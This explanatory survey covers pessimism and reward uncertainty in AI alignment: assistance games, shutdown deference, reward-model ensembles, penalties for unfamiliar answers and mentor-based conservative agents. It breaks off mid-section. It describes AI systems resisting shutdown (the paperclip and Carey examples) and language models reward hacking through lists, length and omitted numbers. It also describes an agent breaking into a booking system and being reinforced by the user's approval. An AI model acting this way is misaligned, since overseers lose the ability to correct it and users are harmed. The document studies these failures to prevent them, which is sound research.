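*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post with comments from Russell and Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers rush to shut it down and point out that it doesn't know the colour. The AI asks them, and once they answer "red", it has no further reason to listen to them.

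The result is terrible because the candidate goals never included what people really want. If they had included it, and the AI had given it a reasonable probability, the makers' alarm would have been strong evidence against paperclips, and an AI that had learned everything would be doing what they wanted. Fully updated deference is therefore harmful mainly when the candidates or the learning rule are wrong, which are the cases people want an off switch for.

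Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. In 10 percent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the goal but prefers the risky action whatever the human orders, including shutdown. One time in 20 this choice yields −50, so the human loses on average. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can get 0.9 on average, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the place where the order applies.

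### Broad priors and better models of people

Russell thinks the paperclip example misrepresents his proposal. In the 2022 exchange, he says an AI could be sure of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would observe, ask permission and act cautiously while it still had something to learn. Even if the prior left out the true goal, he argues, the AI might settle on one that was 0.1 percent different. People would then get at least 99.9 percent of the value, probably far more than they could achieve on their own. Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up with an average goal far from human values.

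Russell's figure of 0.1 percent measures the value people lose when the AI optimizes the wrong goal, so a small error is harmless by definition. But a reward function that is wrong about 0.1 percent of states may give its highest score to the worst state, as in the railway example. The designers would have to know that some candidate reward function leads to good results under strong optimization and that the AI will settle on it. That is much harder to check than whether the prior is broad. Yudkowsky, however, doesn't show that every available learning rule ends in disaster.

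Broad priors are becoming practical. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that plays assistance games in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. But a set that large can still omit whole categories of things people care about outside the game.

A person may also be unable to correct a robot even when the true goal is among the robot's candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants either an L or a second shape. At one point, someone building the L could put the next block on top or at the side, while someone building the second shape must put it at the side. The robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone, so it expects a person who wants the L to choose either position equally often.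 If the robot starts by giving the second shape a probability of 25 percent, a block at the side raises this only to 40 percent, and the robot completes the L. A block on top makes the robot certain that the person wants the L, so neither move can get her the second shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct this with pragmatic inference, as in the example of the red apples. Their robot expects people to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, so a block at the side reveals the other goal immediately. The researchers prove that this works for one class of games. The original robot had the wrong model of how people behave, which a longer list of goals would not have corrected.

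Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the papers on inverse reward design and the off-switch game, discussed such mistakes in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She still recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward. For example, a system that has seen people approve of a little persuasion should not conclude that they want a lot of it. But she says uncertainty doesn't protect against systematically wrong feedback. Suppose a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves. If the AI assumes the user knows what it did, it will infer that the user doesn't mind the break-in, and further approval will make it more certain.

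Dragan has also changed her mind about the main difficulty. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not know that people care about a house of cards standing in it. Current language models do have this knowledge. She now worries that developers train models on human feedback instead of on that knowledge, which they can't yet extract reliably. When she asked a model whether it should make people merely think they were happy, it answered no if it had to explain its answer and yes if it didn't. The knowledge in these models weakens the claim that nobody can supply a candidate close to the intended goal, but developers would still have to identify the right candidate.

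### How the objections affect averaging and worst-case planning

A missing goal harms both averaging and worst-case planning, though not always equally. The robot arm that was 99.97 percent sure of a wrong goal would act on it if it averaged. It would almost certainly do the same if it planned for the worst of ten goals sampled from its beliefs, as in inverse reward design, because all ten would probably be that wrong goal. A robot that plans for the worst case in a fixed set, as in the max-min method, doesn't lose its caution in this way, though its safety is still limited by how broad the set is.

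Armstrong and Mindermann's result affects the two approaches differently. If $R$ and $-R$ are equally likely, every policy has an average value of zero, so an averaging robot has no reason to prefer helping to harming. A worst-case robot values each policy at $-|V(\pi)|$, so it does best with one that achieves nothing under either goal. An assumption that rules out $-R$ solves the problem for both. The max-min method already makes such an assumption, because it only considers rewards that correlate positively with the proxy, and the opposite of such a reward correlates negatively. Quantilizers avoid part of the problem by using people's behaviour directly, without separating it into goals and mistakes.

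Fully updated deference is a stronger objection to averaging. Suppose an agent has learned everything it can and still gives the action in the off-switch game a 1 percent chance of being harmful. An averaging agent values the action at 9.7 and has no reason to accept shutdown. A worst-case agent compares −20 for acting with 0 for being off, and lets people switch it off. But it does so only because shutdown is harmless under every candidate goal. If one candidate gives shutdown a value of −30, perhaps because the agent could have prevented an accident, the worst-case agent resists too, however unlikely that candidate is. It may also resist to keep learning, since ruling out a bad candidate can raise its worst case.

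Either approach can fail if the feedback is systematically wrong. In the restaurant example, each approval lowers the probability of the goals that forbid the break-in. An averaging system gives those goals less and less weight, and a worst-case system drops them once their probability falls below its threshold for plausibility.

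## Whether learned reward models fail in the same places

Developers of language models seldom have an explicit list of possible goals to average over or guard against. They can make one by training several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same human comparisons and treating each as a candidate for the true reward. When one member overrates an answer and the others do not, their disagreement is a warning, and the developer can lower the answer's score. *Pessimism* is lowering an estimated reward according to how uncertain the estimate is. But if every member overrates the same answer, the scores agree and there is no warning.

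### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models into one. The *mean rule* takes their average, $\bar r$. The *minimum rule* takes the lowest, which is worst-case optimization applied to one answer at a time. The *mean-minus-variance rule* uses

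$$\bar r - \lambda\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2 and −4, and all give a second answer −1. The first answer has a mean of 0, a minimum of −4 and a variance of 8. The mean rule picks the first answer, and the minimum rule picks the second. The third rule, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean, picks the first answer only if $\lambda$ is below 1/8.

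The minimum rule guards against an overrated answer as long as one member scores it correctly, but one member that badly underrates a good answer is enough to reject it. A single low score affects the mean rule less, but one member that greatly overrates an answer can raise its average enough for it to win.

The scores also need a common zero point. Human comparisons show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt doesn't change how well a reward model fits them. If one model in the ensemble did this and the others didn't, its score would almost never be the minimum, so it would have little effect on the result. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

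### One formula that contains all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. They imagine an adversary who decides how much weight each reward model gets. The weights start out as $p_i$, usually equal, and the adversary changes them to $q_i$ to make the average score as low as possible. Moving away from the original weights has a price, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the pessimistic score is

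$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i r_i + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Z = \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, the average of $e^{-r_i/\beta}$ under the original weights, and let $q^*_i = p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta} / Z$. The expression in braces then equals

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = q^*$. The pessimistic score is therefore

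$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta + r^2/2\beta^2$. Putting this into the formula and expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r \approx \bar r - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the mean-minus-variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, and it is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. As $\beta$ grows further, the second term vanishes, leaving the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, and the formula approaches that score. For the scores 2, 2 and −4, the formula gives the following values.

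| $\beta$ | Formula | Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ | Adversary's weight on the score of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 35% |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.40 | 48% |
| 1 | −2.91 | −4.00 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | −3.45 | −8.00 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | −3.89 | −40.00 | nearly 100% |

At small values of $\beta$, the mean-minus-variance rule gives the answer a score below −4, although no reward model scored it that low. The rule also depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate from only a few models. With five models and bell-shaped scores, the typical error in the variance estimate is about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

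The formula puts averaging and worst-case planning at two ends of one scale, but the developer must choose $\beta$. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight on the usual KL penalty, mainly for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two need not match. They also show that the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty leads to a formula with the signs reversed, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, in which uncertainty raises the score. For the same three scores and $\beta = 1$, this formula gives +1.6. Pessimism is therefore an additional choice, which a developer has to justify by the risk of reward hacking.

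No value of $\beta$ helps when the members agree. If all three had scored the answer 2, the formula would give 2, even if the true reward were −4.

### Results with simulated preferences

The first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models had encouraging results. Coste and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open models, and copied the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger reward model replaces human judges. This "gold" model had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models under test had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Human judges often disagree, so in some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25 percent of the gold model's judgements. They then trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

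With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy labels. The mean rule overoptimized with noisy labels, but the minimum and mean-minus-variance rules showed no overoptimization in either case.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The ensemble's two pessimistic rules reduced it, but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The ensemble kept its advantage with larger reward models or more training data.

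Ensembles handle the kind of error in this experiment well, because reversing labels at random adds noise without favouring any particular kind of answer. People can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by preferring answers that sound confident, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn the same mistake. In this experiment the gold model was correct by definition, so its own preferences could not count as mistakes.

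In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by replacing three complete reward models with one network that has three small scoring layers on top. They used the lowest of the three scores. In a similar experiment with simulated preferences, this controlled overoptimization about as well as three separate models.

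Three scoring layers may provide all the variety an ensemble needs, or the separate models may have varied little because they all started from the same pretrained network. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that disagreement among scoring layers on a shared network was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the results differ because the earlier study used summaries and theirs used more open-ended questions.

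### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether reward models start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial values and which part of a large collection of web text it is trained on. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. The first two used real human preferences.

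The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, so test scores alone would not have revealed their differences. For Reddit summaries, the largest models predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both tasks with human preferences. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers than models from different runs. This difference remained in larger models.

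These results suggest that an ensemble should include models from different pretraining runs, and the next experiment supports this. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models and the mean rule. They used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the selected summary was better than one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
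|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Combining reward models from different pretraining runs eliminated about a third of the losses, compared with about a seventh for models from a single run, but it requires pretraining five networks. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

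Different types of error may explain the conflict with Coste and colleagues, who found that the mean rule was the one that failed under noise. A cautious rule helps most when a few ensemble members make large, isolated mistakes. Hahami and colleagues add that taking the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which is wasteful when the ensemble is small or its members are similar.

Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the reward in training continued to rise. This happened most often with single reward models. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, it happened only at the smallest size. However, the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share the errors it was supposed to detect. When Eisenstein and colleagues switched to PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking.

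The language models also acquired specific habits. In the preference data for the helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, about 50 percent of the assistant's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer that could be false. In all of these cases, the ensemble went wrong in much the same way as its members.

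The lists are surprising because the answers people preferred contained them no more often than the ones they rejected. The reward models therefore seem to have learned to reward lists without clear support from their data. Only three of the five members raised the proportion of answers with lists to about 50 percent when used alone, so the other two may have rewarded lists less. If so, using the minimum of the members' scores might have limited the effect, but the experiment used the mean. It is harder to see how any rule could have helped with the news summaries, where every member rewarded leaving out numbers.

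### Why the members agree far from their data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors by noting that ensembles tend to disagree when two answers are about equally good. In these cases, small differences in training can change which answer a reward model prefers, and disagreement is a useful measure of uncertainty. But optimization moves the language model towards answers with much higher scores, where the comparison is no longer close. If the reward models all extend the same pattern beyond their data, they will agree about these answers even though there is little evidence for their scores.

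Suppose most answers in the data have about 100 words, and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Three reward models learn to add 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 to the reward for each extra word.

| Length of the answer | First model | Second model | Third model | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 words | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The models' scores for the longer answer are 45 times as far apart, so disagreement does grow with distance from the data. But the models disagree only about how good the answer is, and the minimum rule chooses it by a wide margin. The mean-minus-variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it a score of 8.7, and scores under this rule would keep rising with length until an answer had about 15,000 extra words.

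A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) makes the limitation precise for the mean rule. Suppose each reward model is an independent draw from the same training process, and let $\bar r_\infty$ be the average of all the reward models that the process could produce. Let $R_n$ be the mean score of an ensemble of $n$ models. If a developer trains a language model optimally on $R_n$ with a KL penalty, its expected true reward approaches that of a language model trained on $\bar r_\infty$:

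$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r_\infty)}[r^*],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi(r)$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the training process is right on average, so that $\bar r_\infty = r^*$, a large enough ensemble is as good as the true reward. Otherwise, adding members brings the result closer to that of a biased reward.

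Suppose every reward model overrates an answer by 1 because of a shared bias, and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The typical error of a single model is about 2.2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.3 and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.02, but no number of models can reduce it below 1.

The minimum rule can offset some of this bias, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The lowest of five scores is on average about 2.3 below their expected value, so here the rule more than cancels the bias. But if the independent errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the lowest score is still about 0.9 too high. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the models disagree, which may be unrelated to the size of their shared error.

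A shared bias also matters more as optimization gets stronger. Under a KL penalty, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. With a penalty coefficient of 1, an answer overrated by 1 gets about 2.7 times as much weight as it should, relative to accurately scored answers. With a coefficient of 0.2, it gets about 148 times as much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the resulting loss and use it to explain why reward hacking gets worse when developers relax the penalty.

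The theorem is less useful for deciding how many reward models are enough, because its bound on the gap includes a constant that can itself grow exponentially. With rewards between −5 and 5 and a penalty weight of 1, the constant could be as large as 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles. They suggest collecting information on how much better one answer is than another, since a choice between two answers doesn't show the size of the difference.

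Changing the pretraining seed removes only some possible sources of shared bias. The networks in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment still had the same design, were pretrained on the same kind of web text, and learned from the same labels within each task. Reward models from different developers, trained on different people's judgements, would probably share fewer errors. But if people in general are impressed by a subtly wrong answer, even these models may overrate it.

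### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If reward models agree about strange answers without good evidence, a developer could check directly whether an answer is strange. *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, describes a way to do this with a single reward model. The method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching situations it predicts badly.

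The method starts with the reward model's *features*, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an answer. The developer trains a second, smaller network to predict these features on ordinary answers. This network, the *predictor*, should then do well on answers like those in its training set and badly on others. If $T(y)$ are the features of answer $y$ and $P(y)$ is the prediction, the cautious score is

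$$r(y) - \lambda\,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2.$$

Training the predictor requires no labels, only prompts and a language model's answers to them. In the experiments, the prompts came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Yu, Wu and Block then used best-of-N sampling on new GSM8K problems and on two harder sets, MATH-500 (more advanced mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

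| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, at the best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model alone, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

At N = 512, adding the penalty to the reward model's score improved results on all three sets. On GSM8K, the combination also beat the best result from the reward model alone at any N. So a measure of unfamiliarity can prevent much of the damage from strong optimization, even on types of problem absent from the predictor's training data.

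The last row shows that choosing the most familiar answer, regardless of its score, was nearly as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model back halved accuracy. Accuracy there fell to a tenth of its peak as N grew, which means that the highest scores went mostly to wrong answers. If the scores had merely been uninformative, accuracy would have stayed about level.

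This is a problem for pessimism in general, because subtracting a penalty from an estimate makes sense only if the estimate is informative. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model worked best, but a developer would need a set of correct answers to find that out. They would also need one to choose the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, giving the penalty 60 to 80 percent of the total weight worked best, and a task with a less reliable reward model would need more.

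One of the paper's examples helps explain why the penalty works. In a math problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's. The correct answer is 100. One long, step-by-step solution mistakenly halved David's amount to get Raymond's and arrived at 50. It also didn't put the final number after a special mark, as the instructions required. The reward model ranked this solution first out of 1,000, but with the penalty it fell to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first.

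Yu, Wu and Block conclude that the reward model rewards length as if it were quality, while the penalty favours answers that follow the usual format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following instructions rather than from better reasoning. The penalty selects typical answers, which works well when a language model's typical answer is right. It would be less useful on a problem that the language model solves only once in a thousand attempts, because the correct solution might also look unusual. Quantilizers with a cautious setting have the same limitation.

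The penalty also depends on the predictor failing on unusual answers. Predictors that reproduced the features most accurately were worse at preventing reward hacking, with a final accuracy of about 78 to 80 percent on GSM8K, compared with 81 to 82 percent for simpler ones. Yu, Wu and Block attribute this to the more accurate predictors also reproducing the features of unusual answers. The choice of features matters even more. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the best final accuracy was 74.9 percent.

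Penalizing unfamiliar answers would probably not have prevented the increase in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. About 8 percent of the answers in their data were lists, so a penalty applied to each answer separately would do little to discourage them. The problem appears only when half of all answers are lists. A KL penalty does respond to such a change in frequency, but a rise from 8 to 50 percent adds only about 0.6 to the divergence, which is small compared with the total that reinforcement learning usually produces.

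### Building pessimism into training

Several recent methods apply pessimism at other stages of training. *Uncertainty discounting* divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much several value estimates disagree and by how much human raters disagree. In a simulated grid with "trap" squares that offer a misleading reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6 percent compared with a standard learning algorithm.

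But Singha's experiment assumes that the raters won't all make the same errors. One of its three simulated raters gives highly variable scores at the traps, which guarantees disagreement exactly where the reward is wrong. Singha explicitly states the underlying assumption that the reward's error has an upper limit that rises with uncertainty. When the system relied only on disagreement among its own value estimates, it visited the traps more often, and Singha notes that such estimates can agree by accident.

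Division also raises the scores of uncertain actions with negative values. An action worth −10 with enough uncertainty to divide its value by 5 scores −2, so it ranks above an action certain to be worth −3. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would lower the score instead.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one language model on each. It then bases the probability of each possible answer on the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, much as Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator does.

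With ordinary DPO, answer quality rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while with PEPO it rose and then levelled off. At its best, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1 percent of comparisons for Llama (8 billion parameters) and 87.2 percent for Mistral (7 billion), both open models. The best competing method reached 70.7 and 82.8 percent. For Mistral, using more than two members worsened the results because each had less data to learn from.

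Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO avoids overoptimization given finitely many prompts and answers and enough data. Their theorem requires more ensemble members as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. For 100 prompts with ten possible answers each, it requires 43 members at 95 percent confidence, far more than the two or three in the main experiments. The good results are evidence for the method, but the proof does not explain them. Training the members on separate data makes their errors more independent, as an ensemble needs, but a bias throughout the dataset would be present in every part.

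An ensemble helps only if its members happen to disagree about a bad answer. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search for a reward model that rates the current winner as low as the evidence allows. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimize

$$\big[\text{score of the best-of-}n\text{ answer} - \text{score of a reference answer}\big] + \beta \times \text{error on the human comparisons}.$$

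The first part lowers the score of whichever answer currently wins. The second part keeps the reward model from contradicting the human comparisons too much, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. As the reward model changes, other answers win, and training lowers their scores in turn. This is worst-case planning over all reward models that fit the data reasonably well, and the developer doesn't have to train the candidates one by one.

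Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-64 sampling, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate against the human summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. The results with reinforcement learning were more striking.

| Reward used in training | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without |
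|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. The language model trained on the pessimistic reward model also ended up much further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 114, compared with 9.2 for the one trained on the ordinary reward model with a penalty. Distance from the reference policy therefore isn't harmful in itself, and a KL penalty may exclude some good policies. But the final win rate was only 0.6 points higher than with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, so on this task the main gain was not needing the penalty.

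The accompanying theorem assumes that the network can represent the true reward. It guarantees that best-of-N sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as with any other reward the network can represent, provided that the data cover the answers that reward would select. Under these assumptions, PET could correct some errors that an ensemble would miss. The bias toward lists would be a good test, because preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often, and a reward model that gave lists no weight might fit the comparisons just as well. A bias in the comparisons themselves is harder to remove. If people consistently chose the longer of two summaries, a reward model that gave length no weight would predict their choices badly, and PET would reject it.

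## What a cautious agent falls back on, and what caution costs

A pessimistic score is informative only when compared with another score. Xu and colleagues lowered the score of the winning answer relative to a reference answer, and Eisenstein and colleagues gave their reward models a common zero point. A robot that plans for the worst of its candidate goals also needs a reference point. It tends to choose whichever option counts as zero, so the designer's choice of default can matter as much as the choice of candidate goals.

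### How the zero point changes a worst-case choice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the difficulty in the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design. The zero of each feature in a weighted-sum reward $w^\top\phi$ is usually arbitrary, like zero degrees on a thermometer, so adding the same constants $\phi_0$ to the features of every action shouldn't change the robot's choice. It doesn't change the choice of a robot that averages over the candidate goals, because every action's average moves by the same amount, $\bar w^\top\phi_0$. But a worst-case robot may reverse its choice, because the lowest scores of two actions may come from different candidates, whose scores move by different amounts.

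Suppose a robot can make one of two trips to gather food. The mixed trip yields 2 apples and 2 mushrooms, and the apple trip yields 3 apples. Either a mushroom is worth 3 and an apple 1, or a mushroom is worth 1 and an apple 3, and the robot considers both equally likely. It can count everything it brings home, or only the difference from yesterday's 3 apples.

| | Mushrooms worth more | Apples worth more | Average | Lowest |
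|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed trip, counting everything | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Apple trip, counting everything | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed trip, compared with yesterday | 5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Apple trip, compared with yesterday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaging robot prefers the mixed trip by 2 points whether it counts everything or counts from yesterday. The worst-case robot chooses the mixed trip in the first case and the apple trip in the second. Once an option scores zero under every candidate, a worst-case robot abandons it only for something at least as good under all of them. That is sensible if the option is a safe default, but not if it scores zero only because of how the points were counted.

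Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the zero point deliberately. One gives the robot's starting position a score of zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree. Another gives zero to the average features of its behaviour in training, so it tries to behave as it did there. The third compares each path with all the other available paths, by subtracting

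$$c_i = \log \int \exp\big(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi$$

from the path's reward under candidate $i$. When a few paths are much better than the rest, $c_i$ is close to the highest reward available under that candidate, so this resembles Savage's minimax regret. With a sum over the two trips in place of the integral, the lowest scores are −1.3 for the mixed trip and −5.0 for the apple trip, and their largest regrets are 1 and 5.

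In a preliminary test on simple versions of Lavaland, comparing with training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path despite the lava. They expect the right default to depend on the situation.

### Handing control to a mentor

An agent can also fall back on a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a mentor, who is either a human or a trusted program. The agent considers a set of *world models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any sequence of actions. The goal can differ from one model to another. Under one, the reward may depend on how satisfied the operators are, and under another, on which keys someone presses on a certain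 keyboard.

The agent gives each world model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step, it does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable world models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. That lowest reward is the plan's *pessimistic value*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.
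3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would beat the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose only four world models remain, and the agent is choosing between a familiar plan and a new one.

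| Probability of the world model | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over the models would choose the new plan, which is worth 0.78 against 0.65 for the familiar one. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.85$ would also choose the new plan, because it keeps only the top two models. At $\beta = 0.95$ it also keeps the third and prefers the familiar plan. At $\beta = 0.99$ it keeps all four, both plans have a pessimistic value of zero, and the mentor takes over. Without a mentor, the agent would have no reason to prefer either plan and might well pick the reckless one.

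Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For any such event, if $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. If an action ever causes the event, the mentor will probably have chosen that action. The designers need an upper limit on how much computation a program would need to detect the event, but nobody has to define the event or even be able to recognize it. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen gives the example of everyone being about to die.

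The proof pairs the true world model with a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the event has never happened, the agent's observations cannot distinguish the twin from the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep the twin, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor. Cohen and colleagues later used a similar construction to show how an agent could exploit an imitator.

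The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the twin's initial probability. If that is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999 percent. The agent must then take extremely unlikely models seriously, and more complicated events require an even higher $\beta$. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start helps, because the true model and its twin both gain probability.

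The agent also learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run, while the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. It can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

These results assume that the agent's candidates include the true world model and an accurate model of the mentor. The performance results also require every actual reward to exceed some small positive number, so that the agent doesn't keep calling the mentor because it expects zero reward. Safety in the ordinary sense requires a mentor who won't cause the disaster. Nobody can run the agent with a realistic set of world models, and Cohen wrote that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic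 enough to trust. He suggested approximating the agent with an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Xu and colleagues' PET does something similar with reward models.

### How much help the agent needs

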